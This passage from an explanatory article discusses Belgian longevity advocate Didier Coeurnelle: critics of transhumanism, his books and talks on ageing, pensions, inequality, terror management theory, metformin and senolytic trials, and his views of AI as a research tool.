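TomJo also dismisses the technoprogressives' answer to overpopulation, that people who live longer have fewer children. He objects that wars and ecological disasters multiplied in the twentieth century even as people lived longer. That is a fair reply to the claim that long life makes people responsible, but it doesn't address birth rates.

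Dorthe's fieldwork partly supports each side. He found that most transhumanists showed little interest in the ecological crisis, which makes the group's suspicion understandable. But those he questioned were much less confident in technical solutions than TomJo assumes. They were wary of engineering the climate and doubtful about mining asteroids, and they often ended up recommending small steps closer to voluntary simplicity.

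Neither Coeurnelle nor the association seems to have answered the essay directly. Live Forever Club's *AFT* quotes a general statement that the association promotes technology while "advocating preservation of the environment". The association responded more sharply a year later, after the organisers of a science festival in Grenoble cancelled a debate that two of its members had prepared. The organisers blamed a lack of variety among the speakers. The association had invited local scientists, but none had replied, and its leaders believed that Pièces et main d'œuvre was largely responsible.

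They wrote in their statement that transhumanism would keep advancing if free debate were given up, but people would not understand what was at stake. This is a good argument against cancelling debates, but it does little to answer TomJo, who accused transhumanists of treating change as inevitable, because they assumed that transhumanism would advance anyway. The philosopher Bernadette Bensaude-Vincent, who co-supervised Dorthe's thesis, sees the same fatalism in both camps.

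## What do his books and talks argue about ageing, society and AI?

Coeurnelle made his case to the general public in *Et si on arrêtait de vieillir !*, a 224-page book that the French publisher FYP released on 25 January 2013. According to *Book Release*, an English announcement, he tells the history of the fight against ageing and explains current research. He also assesses what people already try, from diet and psychological balance to aspirin, antioxidants and the hormone DHEA, and discusses pension age, religion and whether the public would accept a right to live longer.

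In the announcement, its promoters call this the first French book to combine all these aspects of life extension. The announcement also prints praise from Miroslav Radman, Aubrey de Grey and Laurent Alexandre, who were hardly neutral reviewers. Coeurnelle had given money to de Grey's research, and Alexandre was still an ally, though AFT-Technoprog disowned him in 2018. Alexandre wrote that the book explains how living radically longer could become "a fundamental human right tomorrow".

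FYP also published *Technoprog*. In January 2016 Coeurnelle told IEET that the book would be called *Technoprogressisme*, with a subtitle about "technological convergence" serving social progress. By November "transhumanism" had replaced "technological convergence" in the subtitle. According to IEET's *TECHNOPROG, le transhumanisme au service du progrès social* (2016), he and Roux cover the movement's history, including its controversies and excesses, and technologies from connected implants to 3D-printed tissue. They also propose a technoprogressive approach to environmental, health and social problems. In his undated biography for I Am Transhuman, Coeurnelle lists only these two books.

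### Longer lives and social security

On 12 January 2015 Coeurnelle spoke at the federal social security service, where he worked, about what longer healthy lives would mean for its budget. His slides, Heales' *Perspectives de progression rapide de la durée de vie en bonne santé* (2015), begin with a dedication in memory of "Marie, Vladimir, Wei, Satya, Fatimah, Jing" and 110,000 others. The next year he used the same number and nearly the same names under the heading "Death toll".

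Neither slide gives a period, but he must have meant 110,000 deaths per day. He told IEET in 2016 that more than 4,000 people die of diseases related to old age each hour, and 110,000 divided by 24 is about 4,583. The daily figure implies about 40 million deaths a year, out of roughly 55 million from all causes at the time. That share is plausible if one attributes most heart disease, cancer and dementia to ageing.

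His main financial argument is that rising life expectancy should reduce health spending. He observed that "every week we gain a small weekend of life", meaning that life expectancy rises by up to three months a year. He concluded that this cuts the number of deaths per year by about 25%, along with the number of people in their last year of life, when medical care tends to cost most.

The arithmetic is correct. If the average age at death rises by three months each calendar year, people born over a twelve-month period will die over a sixteen-month period, so each year has a quarter fewer deaths than it would if lifespans stopped growing. But the saving lasts only while lifespans keep growing at that rate. It also depends on people staying healthy in the years they gain, and Coeurnelle devoted two slides to how hard that is to measure.

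*The Biology of Aging*, a June 2025 brief from the UN Scientific Advisory Board, reports that the gap between total lifespan and years in good health is widening around the world. It warns that much longer lives without better health could cause some public health systems to collapse. Coeurnelle would answer that he wants to slow ageing itself, so that people are ill for less of their lives. The savings he expects depend on achieving that, and past gains in life expectancy do not show that it will happen.

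On pensions, he argued that longer lives allow longer careers, but that a reform would have to consider differences between workers, including income, education, night work and other hard jobs. Poorer workers tend to die earlier, so raising the pension age for everyone would take away a larger share of their retirement. He also called family allowances the "forgotten dimension", since children depend on working adults too.

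He expected population to be manageable in the short and medium term, and cited Bangladesh, where birth rates had fallen steeply over the last 40 years as people lived longer. He said there was time to organise for the period more than 50 years ahead, and asked whether we can condemn our children or parents to death today because a problem might arise in a century. That is a fair challenge to anyone who would block a working treatment, but some problems would come sooner. The UN Scientific Advisory Board expects a larger and older population to use more energy and add to global warming.

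### Would only the rich benefit?

Coeurnelle accepts that private companies might develop the first therapies, but told IEET there was little risk that only the rich would have them for very long. He argued that a therapy is very expensive to develop but can itself be cheap. He compared this with smartphones and gave the example of metformin, a diabetes drug that costs a few cents a dose and that researchers wanted to test against ageing.

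He also expected enormous political, social and economic pressure to make therapies available to everyone. If Google discovered one, he argued, it could sell an expensive pill to millions and be hated, or a cheap one to billions and be loved. He seriously doubted that it would choose "to be evil".

Metformin is a very favourable example, because doctors have prescribed it since the 1950s and any manufacturer may make it. Gene therapy, which Coeurnelle considered the most promising approach in the long term, can be far more expensive. Lenmeldy, a gene therapy for a rare inherited disease that destroys children's nervous systems, went on sale in the United States in 2024 at $4.25 million per patient.

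Part of that price reflects how few patients there are, and a company with billions of customers could spread its research costs over far more people. But the makers of Lenmeldy must also modify each child's own cells, and that work does not become cheap the way phones and tablet computers do. Coeurnelle's argument is therefore strongest for pills, but he did not expect existing pills to extend life radically. He was counting on other treatments to do that, and nobody knows what their price will be.

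Critics doubt that cheaper technology will be enough to prevent inequality. According to CNRS Le Journal, costs should fall significantly, as they did for DNA sequencing, but it is still hard to see how humanity would avoid splitting into two classes. *Transhumanism and enhanced longevity risks a new age of inequality*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), raises the same concern in its title. The UN Scientific Advisory Board adds that large companies focus on affluent populations and that new treatments may be available only in developed regions. Political pressure in Belgium would do little to help patients in a country without a functioning health insurer.

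In the New Yorker article *How to Live Forever and Get Rich Doing It* (2025), the founder of Fountain Life, a longevity clinic for the rich, promises clients early access to new technology, such as a filter to remove spreading cancer from the blood. Coeurnelle could reply that the rich would not keep this advantage forever. But by his count ageing kills about 40 million people a year, so if a treatment worked, even a ten-year delay for everyone else would be a catastrophe.

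### Do people defend ageing because they fear death?

Coeurnelle thinks fear leads people to accept death from old age. In a 2018 interview that Fight Aging! excerpted, he called this unconscious reaction "a variant of Stockholm syndrome", in which hostages come to side with their captors.

He based this on terror management theory, which the psychologists Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon developed in the 1980s. They argued that people manage the terror of knowing they will die by holding on to their culture's values and their self-worth. In a typical experiment, some volunteers write about their own death and others about something unpleasant but harmless, such as dental pain. After a distraction, they all judge someone who has criticised their country. The theory predicts that those who wrote about death will judge more harshly. Researchers call such reminders of death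 "mortality salience".

The theory now looks much less secure than it did when Coeurnelle adopted it, though for years the evidence looked strong. In 2010, Brian Burke and colleagues combined 277 experiments and found a moderate to large effect. But in *Many Labs 4* (2022), Richard Klein and colleagues repeated a classic 1994 experiment in 17 laboratories with 1,550 participants and found no effect, whether or not the original researchers had advised the laboratories. Supporters disputed how the team had handled its samples, and this one failed replication does not refute the whole theory.

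These experiments also don't directly test the claim he uses them to support. Harsh judgements of an unpatriotic essay are weak evidence of attitudes to medicine, and people who dread death might welcome a treatment that postpones it. Coeurnelle himself told IEET about a poll in which 87% of *Daily Telegraph* readers said they would take a pill to live to 120. Newspaper readers who answer such polls are not typical of the public, and 120 is a modest goal by his standards, but the result does not suggest that people are unconsciously defending old age.

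Even if Coeurnelle is right that people resist out of fear of death, they may still have a good point about overpopulation or cost. The same fear could also make longevitists believe too readily in a cure.

Coeurnelle answered critics' objections, sometimes in only a few words. In a 2016 talk to Transpolitica, a British think tank on the politics of technology, he listed seven common objections with a reply to each. His replies in the slides, Heales' *Making longevity politically mainstream* (2016), include "Sustainable world" to overpopulation, "More equality" to inequality, "Passion without fear" to boredom and "Yes, we change" to the objection that the change is too radical.

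These are slogans, and he probably said more aloud. He was planning a campaign with a different message for each audience: children for parents, sustainability for greens, equality for the left, liberty for the right and lower costs for economists. He also treated the fear of death as a tactical question, asking whether campaigners should mention terror management at all.

### The case for public research

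Coeurnelle wants public bodies to prioritise research against ageing. In a 2015 talk, he argued that a euro spent on it could help billions of people, millions of them Belgian. A year later, he described the choice between public and private money as one between the risks of inequality and of inefficiency or "blockage", and suggested using both sources.

He also told politicians that long-term projects are "in a way less risky", presumably because nobody can judge the results before the next election, and added "but please act really". He wanted a "moonshot", and compared 1957–1969, from the first satellite to the first moon landing, with 1976–2016 to argue that progress is neither certain nor uniform and that societies can choose their priorities. This argument is more cautious than his claim in the 2015 talk that the question about delayed ageing is not "if" but "when", "at what pace" and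 "for whom". That claim is closer to the fatalism TomJo complained of.

Metformin perhaps best supports Coeurnelle's case for public funding. In January 2016 he called it the most promising therapy "on the close horizon", because American researchers planned to test it on 3,000 mostly healthy older people. Eight years later, the organisers had still not raised all the money for that trial. A drug that costs a few cents is easy to share, but it is hard to fund because no company can expect to earn much from it. This weakens his hope that private companies would do the work.

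The drug itself has been less impressive. In the British MET-PREVENT trial, reported in 2025, Miles Witham and colleagues gave metformin or a placebo to 72 frail or nearly frail older people with weak muscles. After four months, those on metformin walked no faster than those on the placebo, and many tolerated the drug poorly. The trial was small and its participants were already in decline, so it does not show whether metformin would delay ageing in healthier people.

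Coeurnelle was more measured about senolytics, drugs meant to clear senescent cells. In a 2018 interview, he said they would be interesting even if their effect was moderate, while Fight Aging! introduced the interview by announcing that the first working rejuvenation therapies already existed. He expected people outside the longevity movement to start asking for senolytics, perhaps even for reimbursement by social security, and thought "deathists" would struggle to oppose what were "in a way, very classical drugs".

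The results so far give insurers little reason to pay. Joshua Farr and colleagues (2024) tested a combination of two senolytics in 60 postmenopausal women. After 20 weeks, the treatment had not significantly reduced bone breakdown, the trial's main measure. The UN Scientific Advisory Board is more positive, finding "some promise" in trials for diabetes, Alzheimer's disease, osteoporosis, eye disease and cancer. But it says scientists need to understand senescent cells better, partly because the body also uses them to heal wounds.

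Coeurnelle wants human tests to go faster. In 2016 he proposed a "right or even duty to test", especially for people with terminal diseases. He told IEET that dying patients who give informed consent to experimental treatments are probably luckier than those who have only ordinary drugs. He also welcomed it when Liz Parrish, the head of BioViva, tried her company's gene therapy on herself. He admitted that this was not a proper blind trial but said that science "does not progress only with perfect experiments". That is true, but one patient without a comparison group can show very little. A duty to test would also be hard to reconcile with his principle that people should live longer only "if they wish so".

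### Is radical life extension within reach?

In his 2016 talk, Coeurnelle assumed that it was "probably possible" to find a treatment against ageing within 30 years, though it would be complicated and expensive. He argued that some trees do not appear to age and that no limit like the speed of light prevents such a treatment. In the 2015 talk, he had cited worms whose lives researchers lengthened sevenfold. These examples make a treatment conceivable, but they do not show that anyone can develop one for humans by 2046.

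In 2015 he told his colleagues that "we do not really know" why we age, and listed several competing theories, including accumulated errors and genes that help the young but harm the old. He called extending the maximum lifespan "incredibly arduous" and correctly predicted that Calment's record of 122 years would stand until at least 2020. Ten years later, the UN Scientific Advisory Board also wrote that the biology of ageing "remains a fundamental mystery". It noted that some scientists find the field too optimistic and too eager for funding. One of the critics it cites is David Gems, a panellist at Coeurnelle's first symposium in 2012.

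Coeurnelle hoped to reach "longevity escape velocity", the point at which life expectancy rises by at least a year every year. People's expected remaining lifespan would then stop shrinking as they got older. He put the current gain at three months a year, or perhaps six, and said we could become immortal "without realising it". He told the social security officials that the first person to live to 1,000 might already have been born, but would not yet be 150 in 2050.

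In *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century* (2024), Jay Olshansky and colleagues studied death rates from 1990 to 2019 in the countries where people live longest, as well as in Hong Kong and the United States. They found that gains in life expectancy had slowed overall, and concluded that at most about 15% of women and 5% of men are likely to reach 100 unless medicine can markedly slow biological ageing.

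Coeurnelle's case depends on that exception. Olshansky's data show that Coeurnelle cannot assume past progress will continue, as he did with his "small weekend" each week, but they do not show that slowing ageing is impossible. There is still a case for public research, because a treatment that delayed several diseases by a few years would be extremely valuable even if nobody lived past 122.

More scientists now support that research in public. Coeurnelle said in 2018 that the public might support it sooner if more of them spoke out. De Grey expected public support to come only after scientists had produced an "immortal" mouse. Fight Aging!'s *The Dublin Longevity Declaration* describes an appeal that some leading ageing researchers have since signed, along with founders of companies that would profit from more interest in the field.

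### AI as a research tool and a risk

Coeurnelle has mostly discussed AI as a way to speed up research. He told IEET in 2016 that without AI, huge investments or both, a breakthrough could take "many years more", especially in Europe and the United States, where the law makes it hard to test treatments quickly on people and animals. He wanted researchers to run as many experiments as possible on computers or in laboratory dishes first, and urged longevity advocates to use and improve AI for fundamental research on ageing.

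In his Transpolitica talk, he said that an AI "would probably not suffer of mortality salience", so it could presumably judge life extension without the fear he attributes to humans. That is doubtful for AI trained on human writing, which may pick up human attitudes to death. He also called longer life "a human right in progress" and "an A.I. duty in progress", perhaps meaning that a capable AI would be obliged to help save lives.

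He has also written about existential risks, dangers that could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future. The essay collection *Envisioning Politics 2.0* (Transpolitica, 2015) includes his chapter "Longevity, artificial intelligence and existential risks: opportunities and dangers". In June 2017 the Lifeboat Foundation announced a filmed interview with him, "Life Extension and Existential Risks". The foundation said he discussed his projects and advised other activists on how to help rejuvenation research, but its announcement named no particular danger.

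AI has become more useful to ageing research since then. The UN Scientific Advisory Board credits it with better estimates of biological age, faster drug discovery and a revolution in predicting the shapes of proteins. *A mini-rant abut AI and longevity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, doubts that even a superintelligent AI could easily defeat ageing. The post argues that longevity research has no supply of data comparable to the billions of examples from which AI learned to produce language and art.

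Health records could fill part of that gap. Coeurnelle gave a keynote on personal autonomy in sharing health data at the 2024 Longevity Summit in Dublin.
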